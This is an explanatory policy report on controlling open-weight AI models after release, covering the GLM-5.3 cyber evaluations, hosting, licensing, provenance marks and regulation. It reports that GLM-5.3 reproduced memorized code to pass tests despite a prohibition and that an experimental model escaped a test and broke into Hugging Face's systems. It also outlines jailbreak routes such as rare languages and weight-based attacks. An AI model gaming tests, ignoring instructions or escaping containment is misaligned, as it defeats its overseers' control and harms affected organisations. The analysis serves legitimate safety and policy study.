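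The security company Irregular used the officially released weights for its tests in October. According to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model did not refuse any of 13 simulated attacks, which were based on real incidents and required several dependent steps. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines and extracted the target data.

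Scores for finding flaws may partly reflect memorization. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had used a memorized copy of the original. The model repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when Irregular had forbidden it. CyberGym may have a similar weakness, since it consists of known flaws. Z.ai restricted internet access during that test to prevent cheating, but this doesn't remove what a model has memorized. Memorization is a much less likely explanation when a model finds flaws that nobody had found before.

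Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This agrees with Z.ai's claim, and the institute does not sell a competing model.

### Lambert's reply

On October 6, Nathan Lambert responded to the warnings by arguing that the case for banning open models was weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (summarized in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

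The observation counts against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks. If each serious attack with GLM-5.3 had a 5% chance of becoming public by October 6 with the model correctly named, a hundred attacks would almost certainly have produced at least one known case, but ten would have had about a 60% chance of producing none. The period was also only 39 days, and criminals need time to set up a new tool.

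The October evaluations came after Lambert's reply and strengthen the evidence that the model can carry out attacks. They can't show whether anyone has used it in an attack, because Irregular and the Japanese institute tested the model rather than investigating real break-ins. Lambert and Fasano were largely answering different questions, one about harm so far and the other about what attackers can now do.

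### What two weeks could achieve

Stronger refusals were probably the least valuable use of the delay. People who run an open model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, as NIST (2026), the agency that houses CAISI, noted in its July report on GLM-5.2. Refusals added in August would mainly affect hosted use, and Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that even this protection was weak.

Two weeks was also too short for most outside testing. CAISI's assessment appeared 34 days after the launch, and the reports from Anthropic, Irregular and Japan came later still, so none of them could have influenced the release. A five-week delay would have been enough for CAISI's findings if the center could have done the same work as quickly before the weights were public. Z.ai had announced the approximate release date on the first day, which made it harder to act on bad news because postponing the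 release would have disappointed users and investors.

Repairing software could do more good, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whatever happens to the model. Z.ai's count averages about nine flaws per project, including four of medium or high severity. A well-staffed team might fix four flaws in two weeks, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The projects had somewhat longer than two weeks if Z.ai's partners reported the flaws before the launch.

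Users then have to install the fixes. Suppose every fix were ready on August 14 and half of the remaining vulnerable machines installed it every 30 days. By August 28, 28% of the machines would be patched, and after 90 days, 88% would be. Until users install a fix, it can help attackers by showing where the flaw was. In the tests by Ament and colleagues, GLM-5.3 later built attacks from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

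Anthropic gave defenders much longer. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to April 7, together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access. That was 143 days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though this figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how many were fixed. The comparison still suggests that defenders got most of their warning from the gap between closed and open models, which AISI estimated in July at four to seven months for cyber skills. Two more weeks lengthen that gap by roughly a tenth.

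The delay was therefore useful but short. It gave subscribers and partners a chance to scan their own code before attackers had private copies. Cornelißen finds it notable that a company known for fast releases postponed one at all over cyber risk. Uren argues that governments should put more effort into securing systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". Even if Uren is right, a delay can help defenders who use the time to secure their systems.

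Z.ai could have made the delay more useful by tying the release to results instead of a date, such as waiting until the makers of the most important affected software had shipped their fixes or an outside evaluator had reported. Either condition would need a time limit, since one slow software maker could otherwise delay the release indefinitely. Waiting also hurts defenders. Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyze a flaw in the maintainer's own software. When people can run a model themselves, no provider can block such work.

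## What can still be controlled after release

Z.ai can't recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded since August. But most people who want an open-weight model get it from one of a few websites or use it through a company that runs it, and those sites and companies can still refuse someone access. Licenses and laws also bind some of the people who modify or sell a model, although enforcing them depends on knowing which model someone is using and where it came from.

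### Hosting sites

Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope control which files they offer and who may download them. Tse and colleagues consider these sites and the companies that deploy models the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. A site's staff can see which account uploaded a model, what the uploader wrote about it and what other users have complained about, but they have to run the model to learn more.

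10a Labs found thousands of models with weakened safety behavior by searching Hugging Face, and the site could find them the same way. Model descriptions help with such searches as long as uploaders are candid, but if Hugging Face began deleting these models, uploaders would probably stop mentioning that they don't refuse requests.

Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content rules. Testing is hard because there are many models with different designs, and new ones arrive constantly. At ten minutes each, testing 3 million models would take 500,000 hours of computer time. Testing only the 1.5% of repositories that account for nearly all downloads would take 7,500 hours, which a large site could manage, but a dangerous model with a few hundred users would go untested.

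A test would also misclassify some models. The models in the 10a Labs survey and their compressed copies make up about 0.4% of the site. A test that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everything else would produce about 10,500 correct flags and 30,000 false ones. The site would then have to decide whether a model without refusals breaks its rules, since safety researchers use such models too.

A gated download can also help a project reach its users later. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a Swiss open model, describes a download page on Hugging Face that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The project could use the same record to send warnings, though only to people who downloaded the model there.

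Removing a model from Hugging Face leaves existing copies in use. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026), anyone who makes a repository public gives every user a perpetual, irrevocable license to use, copy, distribute and modify its contents through the site. A developer who regrets a release therefore can't rely on those terms to make others take down derivatives of the model.

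### Companies that run the models

A company that runs an open model for customers can still filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts. These companies probably handle most use of the largest open models, which few people can run themselves. They have much less control over the small models that people can run on home computers.

The host has the logs, but the developer usually knows more about the model's faults. Tse and colleagues suggest shared systems for early warning and incident response. They also suggest that developers study abuse of similar closed services for clues to how people misuse downloaded copies. Those clues will be weakest for the worst uses, because people who expect a service to block them have the most reason to run a private copy.

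These controls fail when a customer moves to a less careful host, and even GLM-5.3's license gives Z.ai no say over the smaller ones.

### Use restrictions in licenses

Even when a developer can't monitor its users, it can still tell them which uses are prohibited. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 85% had an explicit license, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it.

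They doubt that many of these policies would hold up in court. A policy binds people who have agreed to it or at least had fair notice of it, and US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that a website merely links to. A policy may also contradict the model's license. Apache 2.0 lets people use, modify and share a model for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative doesn't approve licenses that forbid use in a particular field.

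A license also depends on copyright, because it gives permission to do things that copyright would otherwise forbid. No court has settled whether model weights have copyright. Copyright requires a human author, and a training program produces the weights. If the weights have no copyright, people who never agreed to a contract may not need the developer's permission to copy them.

The Apertus gate gives notice to the person who clicks through it and gets their agreement. But the weights also have an Apache 2.0 license, so that person can pass them on to someone who hasn't agreed to anything.

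Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also question whether such terms mean much and point out that people regularly break them. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's Llama models although the license explicitly prohibited it. Such terms are most likely to influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

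### Whether the restrictions survive in derivatives

Whoever publishes a modified model has to restate the original's license terms, because they don't carry over automatically. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often publishers do this. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and the one it came from. They then selected 1,916 original models whose licenses restricted harmful uses and followed 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away, where each step is one modification, such as fine-tuning, merging or compression.

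A program checked whether each descendant's license still showed such restrictions. The share that did fell by half every 1.31 steps. At h steps from the original, it was therefore roughly

2^(−h/1.31),

or 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often an outsider could tell from the public record which restrictions applied to a model. This requires usable records for both the model and its ancestors. Outsiders could identify the restrictions for only 38% of models one step from the source. The share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. They call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because that is where the share drops below their chosen limit of 20%. The result at one step is probably more important, since most derivatives are only a few steps from their source.

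The program's judgments were fairly reliable. On 200 licenses that a person and a language model had also labeled, 96% of the restrictions it reported were real, and it found 91% of those present. But the study covers one site at one time and excludes repositories with restricted access, so it may miss some developers who took more care. It also measures what is on the public record, and a restriction can still apply in law after its record has disappeared.

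License restrictions persist somewhat better in ordinary software. Among Python packages that build on code with a strict sharing license, the average strictness fell by about half in the first step, then leveled off. Software packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, while a model's weights contain no such list. The comparison is loose because sharing licenses govern access to code, not harmful use.

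Xu and colleagues simulated rules that a hosting site could impose on models without a usable license record. Letting these models inherit a label from their ancestors didn't move the horizon when the site enforced the rule for fewer than half of them, partly because many had no labeled ancestor. Requiring every affected model to have a label, with "restrictive" as the default, worked better, moving the horizon to about 20 steps on average at 75% enforcement. Some of that gain is nominal, because a default label completes the record without showing what the original developer intended.

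Restrictions are even less likely to reach finished applications. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licenses written for machine learning were kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. Someone who wants to know whether a customer-service bot is allowed to do something will therefore often have to identify its underlying model first.

### Tracing a derivative to its source

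A developer can hide a mark in the weights before release. Casper and colleagues describe two main kinds. One makes the model respond to a secret prompt in an unusual way, and the other is a faint pattern in the weights.

In a simplified version of the second kind, the developer chooses a secret sequence k₁, k₂, …, kₙ of +1s and −1s and adds εkᵢ to each of n weights, where ε is a very small number. To check a suspect model, the developer subtracts the unmarked weights from the suspect's weights to get the differences dᵢ, and calculates

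S = k₁d₁ + k₂d₂ + … + kₙdₙ.

Changes unrelated to the secret mostly cancel out, while the mark adds nε to the total, S. If later fine-tuning shifts the weights at random with standard deviation σ, S varies with a standard deviation of about σ√n, so the mark stands out by ε√n/σ standard deviations. With a million marked weights, that is 10 standard deviations even if σ is a hundred times ε. A faint mark can therefore survive changes much larger than itself, provided they are close to random.

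A clear match is strong evidence that the suspect model descends from the marked one. If every approved applicant receives a differently marked copy, a match can also show whose copy leaked. It can't show who is using the model or what they are doing with it.

Casper and colleagues report that some marks in the weights resist removal well but remain vulnerable to combinations of changes and to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's output. Marks meant to show up in a model's text are often weaker and can become undetectable after common modifications such as compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning.

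Researchers can infer a model's ancestry even if nobody has put an identifying mark in it. Two models trained from scratch start from different random weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so a statistical test can estimate whether two models had independent origins. Researchers have also reconstructed family trees from weights alone. These methods can show that two models are related even when the uploader hides or lies about the connection, but they don't show whether anyone broke a rule.

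Casper and colleagues list several cases that current methods handle badly, including merged models with more than one parent, distillation into a different design and deliberate disguise. Scale is another problem, because comparing 3 million models with a hundred popular base models would take 300 million tests. Even a test that wrongly found a relationship only once in a million comparisons would produce about 300 false matches, so a site should look for other evidence before it deletes anything.

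Most of these methods need the suspect model's weights, but a person who runs a modified model as a paid service reveals only its replies. A secret prompt might still identify the model, and researchers have begun to infer a model's ancestry from its replies.

Other methods would let a developer prove facts about how it trained a model, for example that it left out a certain kind of data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights currently takes far too much computation. Developers have done little with any of these techniques in public. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of provenance methods.

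### Rules in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for open models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they generally apply to models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

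The duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, which could seriously affect public health, safety, security or society across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate other models. Training usually takes an estimated six operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 50 billion weights per token passes the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

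| Duty | Qualifying open license, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Exempt | Yes |
| Model evaluation, and reduction of systemic risks | No | Yes |
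| Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemptions, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, without charging for the model. The license must let people access, use, modify and share the model freely. Under the Commission's guidelines, quoted in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a license missing even one of these four rights doesn't count as free and open-source. A developer that adds broad use restrictions to prevent misuse therefore risks losing the exemptions.

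The provider of an open model with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay. But it has no logs from private copies, so it may first hear of an incident from a customer, a host or a newspaper.

People who modify a model usually don't become its provider. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, they become one only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, a modification is significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't know or estimate that original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data.

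This rule of thumb exempts most hobbyists, but it would also miss the most worrying modifications. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06% as many tokens as the model's original training, far below a third, and removing refusals usually takes less. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk, since the amount of computing used is only an indication, but it would then have to find the person responsible.

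A developer can also shift its duties as provider to another company. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the original developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

China's binding rules for generative AI services date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. *Beyond the Binary* describes them as focusing on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and paying less attention to testing advanced models for unexpected behavior.

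Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on June 12 the U.S. Commerce Department required a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's hosted models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone. Khawam argues that export controls can also reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

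An earlier US export rule explicitly exempted published weights. According to the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*, the government judged that the benefits of publishing weights without a license outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted models built from published weights if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was higher. Nearly all derivatives met this condition. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025.

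### Guidance and proposals

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), as cited by Tse and colleagues, advises developers and open-source communities to work together on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying who is responsible for security. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared the framework under the direction of the country's internet regulator and released it on September 14, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 had already responded to the global spread of open-source models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted.

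The framework isn't law. In an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can use to judge a company. The interviewer adds that it sets out prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models. Large Chinese developers therefore have good reason to follow it, unlike anonymous users abroad.

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI are before the US Congress, but none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Prior approval matters more for open models than for hosted ones, because the government can't effectively block weights after publication. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers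 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If someone else had modified an open model, a court might have to decide how much of the blame was theirs.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an academic paper, instead proposes that companies distributing open models commercially bear proportionate legal responsibility for harms they could have foreseen. These companies are easier to find than most users and can change what they offer. The rule would give hosts a reason to filter and monitor, but it might also lead them to drop models from small projects that can't supply much safety documentation.

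### What an open project should do after release

Much of the following is good practice rather than a legal requirement, and a small project can do most of it cheaply.

1. Keep the documentation current. Chae and colleagues recommend recording which models a new one descends from, which other models helped to train it, where its safety behavior comes from and how the developer tested it. The project should describe the conditions under which refusals failed, because a warning that the model "may generate harmful content" gives a deployer nothing to check. It should also fill in the fields that hosting sites can search. *Don't Trust the Label* reports that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets in this way.

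2. State the license and any prohibited uses on the model's own page, and ask people who publish derivatives to repeat them and name the base model. Projects that rely on the EU exemptions should check first that the restrictions don't cost them their open-source status.

3. Open a channel for reports, with a private address for flaws that would be dangerous to publish. A useful report gives the exact version, any modifications, the request, the reply and the settings. The project should say how soon it will answer and promise not to take legal action against people who test the model in good faith. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers don't consistently offer such protection.

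4. Decide in advance who will handle a serious report, and keep a log of incidents and responses. The project should contact the main hosts early, since they can filter requests or suspend the model while it works on a repair. If the model counts as a systemic risk in the EU, the log will also help with reports to the AI Office.

5. Publish corrected versions under new version numbers, with a list of changes and fresh safety tests. A warning on the old version's page should link to the new one. If the fault is serious, the project can restrict or remove the old files while keeping a copy for researchers.

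6. Notify people who build on the model. The project can find many of them through download gates and the base-model tags on hosting sites. It should contact later generations directly where possible, because a warning that 60% of developers pass on at each step reaches only about 22% of models three steps away. The notice should identify the affected versions and include a simple test, so that a clinic that has fine-tuned the model for bookings can check whether its own copy has the fault.

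## The dispute over openness and misuse

All of these measures apply after a developer has published its weights. In July 2026, large companies began to argue publicly about whether the developers of the strongest models should publish theirs. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), to ask US policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

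A project can publish its weights, its training data and methods, or its safety findings without publishing the rest, though people on both sides often treat openness as a single choice.

### What each kind of openness discloses

| What the project publishes | What researchers gain | What users gain | What defenders gain | What someone who means harm gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A model they can examine from the inside | Private use that nobody can cut off | A tool they can adapt and run in an emergency | A copy nobody monitors, and stronger attacks |
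| Training data and methods | A way to trace behavior to its source | A check for leaked test questions | A chance to review the code and filters | Knowledge of gaps in the data and of how the filters work |
| Safety findings | Tests to repeat and improve | A basis for choosing a model | Known failures to guard against | A list of weaknesses, some of them permanent |

Users of a model with published weights can test exactly the files they will run, whereas a company that hosts a model may later serve a different one under the same name. But *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks designed with access to a model's weights worked better than the best attacks designed without it. Some of those attacks also worked on unrelated models, so publishing one model's weights can make other models less safe, including closed ones.

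Users can search published training text for benchmark questions, and finding them would suggest that a high score partly reflects memorization. Published code lets outsiders look for malicious scripts, which researchers have found in some models on sites like Hugging Face. But an attacker can use the same files to see which languages are rare in the safety training, and requests in those languages get past refusals more often. Someone who knows how a project filters its text can also publish harmful web pages that pass the filter. Zingg and colleagues find this especially worrying because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after the weights are public.

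Even if a developer publishes everything, outsiders can't confirm that the weights were trained on the published data. Anyone can rebuild an ordinary program from its source code and compare the two versions bit by bit, but training a frontier model twice on the same data gives two different sets of weights, and few organizations could afford the second run. A dishonest developer could also hide a backdoor in a few documents. Methods for verifying a training run have worked on models with about a billion weights, but not yet on frontier models. Developers can instead train inside protected hardware that signs a record of the process, but then users have to trust the chip manufacturer. So far, this has worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

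Tse and colleagues want developers who report safety findings to disclose whether monitoring covers a model's full reasoning or only its final answer, and what risk remains. A hospital could use this information to choose a model, but an attacker could use it to find what nobody is checking. Software makers can usually repair a flaw before the details are published. Language models have no equally reliable repair, and Zingg and colleagues point out that a quick one sometimes only hides the fault better. But secrecy doesn't protect an open model for long, because attackers can test their own copies indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to publish which kinds of request cause failures, and how often, without the exact wording.

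### Whether to publish harmful examples

Suppose an open project has collected 10,000 conversations in which users asked for something harmful, each with the request, the assistant's reply and a moderator's label. The requests and labels are enough to train a request filter. Training a reply filter also requires examples of harmful replies, and researchers need those examples to study why the assistant complied.

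Publishing the requests would do little to help someone who means harm, because anyone can think of a harmful question. Publishing the replies is more dangerous, because a large set of compliant answers could help someone train a model to comply with harmful requests, though this matters little when the answers are insults or clumsy scams. If 200 of the 10,000 conversations contain correct technical answers about weapons, the project could share those only with vetted researchers and publish the rest.

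A guard model trained on the public part would then have no examples of the most serious harm. The project could instead train a guard on the whole collection and publish only the guard, which would give others much of the benefit without releasing the text. But Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that attacks succeed more often when the attacker can access the guard.

The project must also decide whether to publish how many examples it has in each language. A count of 6,000 in English and three in Amharic would show an attacker where the safety training is thin, but it would also show Amharic speakers where to help. Publishing the counts is probably worth it, since an attacker could find the weak languages anyway by trying the same request in twenty languages. The case for withholding a random tenth of the requests is stronger, because that keeps them useful for testing.

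### What openness has made possible

The best-documented benefit of open weights is safety research. Much of what researchers know about weaknesses in language models comes from open ones, and they have applied it to closed models too. Thinking Machines cites the finding that refusal training is shallow, which researchers could make only by studying weights directly. Latif and colleagues could compare a model's safety after each stage of training because Ai2 had published every stage.

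A closed developer could give researchers similar access in private, but the developer decides who gets it. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that some providers offer special access for research on defenses, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which open-weight developers were more transparent on average than other developers, especially about how they had built their models. This is only a correlation, and a developer can publish weights while disclosing almost nothing else. As a group, developers scored lowest on disclosing the effects of their models after release, averaging 15%.

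Running a model locally protects the user's access to it as well as their privacy. A US export order led Anthropic to disable two hosted models in June 2026, but such an order could not have switched off a downloaded model. The user still depends on someone else for the next, better model, and running a large one isn't cheap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that open models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic回应开源争议，英伟达进一步牵头成立AI联盟*, a Chinese business report, objects that companies also have to pay for engineers to adapt the model and for checks on licenses and data rules.

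People can also adapt an open model to a language that large developers neglect, which costs much less than training a new model. The nine-billion-weight assistant that did well on harmful prompts in African languages was adapted this way. Whoever adapts a model takes on some of the safety work. The Brazilian project, for example, had to teach its Portuguese assistant to refuse harmful requests.

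The strongest recent evidence that defenders need open models comes from Hugging Face. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked analysis of some of the malicious code. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

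This is a single case, and a closed provider could have helped by giving a verified defender access to a less restricted model. But a company under attack may not have time to apply for that access. Keeping weights private also hadn't prevented the attack, since the intruder was a model whose weights OpenAI had never published.

The economic benefit is harder to document. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight AI and relied partly on estimates for open-source software, one of which puts the software's long-run contribution to national economies at about 2.2%.

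Many supporters of open weights also want to keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies. Casper, who mostly researches safeguards, thinks it is hard to overstate the benefits of spreading power and enabling safety research. But the cost of training still excludes most organizations, so open weights spread the use of models more than the ability to make them.

A company can publish a model to keep rivals out. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, quoted by Willison (2026), chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He thought this would help deter competitors from publishing equally strong models and make it harder for newcomers to raise money.

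### The case against releasing the most capable models

Nobody can recall published weights, and publishing a safer version doesn't protect people from misuse of the old one. Users who install a fix for a flaw in their web browser are safe from that flaw, but someone using a model to plan an attack has no reason to switch to a safer version, and the victims may never have used the model. Zingg and colleagues regard this as a basic difference between open-source software and language models.

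Publishing a model's weights also gives the model to criminals, governments and disturbed individuals all at once. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an online post from February 2026, extends this concern to loss of control. It argues that even if the leading laboratories learn to control their own systems, many people will run open models with few controls or none. The post still calls open models an important public good and doesn't support regulating them yet.

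The post also discusses a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*. He expects that by the time open models become very dangerous, closed ones will be so far ahead that their owners can find and stop a terrorist group using an open model. The post objects that this would require worldwide surveillance, which few AI leaders would publicly support and no country could impose alone. The threat might also arrive before the systems meant to stop it.

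Most estimates put open models only a few months behind, so Kokotajlo's reply looks weak for now. It would become stronger if progress sped up so much that a few months meant a very large difference in ability.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength. In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei replied that broad access may be at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

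Suppose a software maker scans its product with the same model an attacker will use. The model can find 100 flaws, and the maker fixes 95. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of the other five, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. This seems to favor attackers heavily, since they will probably find a flaw even after the maker has fixed 95% of them.

But the remaining flaws are probably ones the model rarely finds, especially if the maker scanned many times. If the attacker has only a 2% chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%. Defenders using the same model as attackers can therefore have the advantage if they scan first and thoroughly.

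Defenders also have to get repairs to users. OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists systems too old to receive updates, inconsistent patching and flaws in widely used open-source components. It also notes that attackers can benefit from models much less capable than the most advanced ones. If the maker of a hospital device no longer issues updates, finding another flaw in it won't make the hospital safer unless the hospital can replace or isolate the device. Better models may therefore favor attackers while old software remains in use, and favor defenders once makers routinely scan their products before selling them.

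Whether open weights help defenders more than restricted access does is a separate question. Anthropic's Glasswing program gave selected organizations a strong model without giving it to attackers. Open weights are better for defense only if they help the defenders such programs miss more than they help the attackers the programs keep out. Those defenders include volunteers who maintain small projects and, for a critical period, Hugging Face. The programs keep attackers out only until an open model catches up, which recently took about four months.

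Biology may favor attackers more. Amodei worries that capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid vaccines. A vaccine maker with a better model would still have to run trials and scale up production.

An attacker also faces physical obstacles. In Hong and colleagues' trial, access to AI didn't significantly raise the number of beginners who completed the core laboratory tasks, although the models tested are now old. Defenders can also act before an attack. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose stricter screening of orders for custom DNA. If that screening worked well, a capable open model would be less dangerous. Until it does, the case for withholding a model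 that can really help a beginner is stronger in biology than in software.

Zingg and colleagues think openness currently favors attackers who target the assistant itself, for example with jailbreaks. Finding a weakness depends mostly on how much computing power someone is willing to use, and attackers may be willing to use more because they benefit directly.

### Who takes which side

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to develop and share open tools for defense. The alliance lists more than 100 partners. Hugging Face, for example, has offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors file format, which stores weights without any code that could run on a user's computer. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models and wants strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation, but it opposes blanket restrictions. AI News points out that companies like Nvidia, IBM and Dell sell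 more computing and services when more models are available, whoever made them.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics have accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of trying to protect that business. Amodei denies this and says he has never advocated a ban. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would shield US AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals. That argument is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the accusation. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, as well as controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation. In August he called the choice between regulation and wide distribution a false one, according to Fortune (2026).

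OpenAI's leaders support open models but keep the company's strongest ones closed. In early 2025, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an October 2026 interview summarized by 赵 in *Altman深度访谈*, he predicted a huge wave of cyberattacks from open models. He thought society would have to accept some serious incidents in return for the freedom open models bring, and that the political process should decide how much risk is acceptable. The people harmed in those incidents may not be the ones who benefit. OpenAI's action plan rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced cyber abilities to a few selected organizations.

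The Republican chairs of two US House committees object mainly to where the models come from. They regard American companies' growing use of Chinese open models as a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They recommend keeping those models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. These measures could reduce dependence on China, but they wouldn't prevent someone from downloading Qwen and using it for fraud.

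Chinese developers have gained a large foreign audience by publishing their models. Seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's top ten for August were Chinese, according to Mozilla figures cited by Hall. Their approaches to risk differ. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 and later co-wrote a framework that sets lower danger thresholds for open models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues.

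Academic researchers also have a stake in the dispute because many need open weights for their work, but few of those cited here defend unlimited release. Zingg and colleagues conclude that no level of transparency is always best for users, who should consider the weights, data and methods separately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that opening some models' weights might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping other models closed might hold back science or concentrate power.

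### Openness that depends on capability and readiness

Several groups therefore want the degree of openness to depend on what a model can do and how well society can cope with it. Thinking Machines proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The company has a financial interest in this approach because it sells hosted fine-tuning, an option between a closed service and public weights. It is also a partner in Nvidia's alliance.

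Özcan and colleagues would set stricter release conditions for more capable models, and might limit some weights to verified users with approved purposes. They also want AI safety institutes to work with specialists who already follow particular dangers. For example, the international body that oversees the chemical weapons ban has a scientific board that reviews new technologies. Such a board could help judge whether laboratories and chemical suppliers are ready for a given model.

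The main difficulty is using "readiness" to decide whether to release a model. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled how to measure readiness or what evidence would justify moving to the next step. A developer can always defend the choice it prefers, by citing progress in society's defenses if it wants to publish or a gap in them if it wants to keep its model closed.

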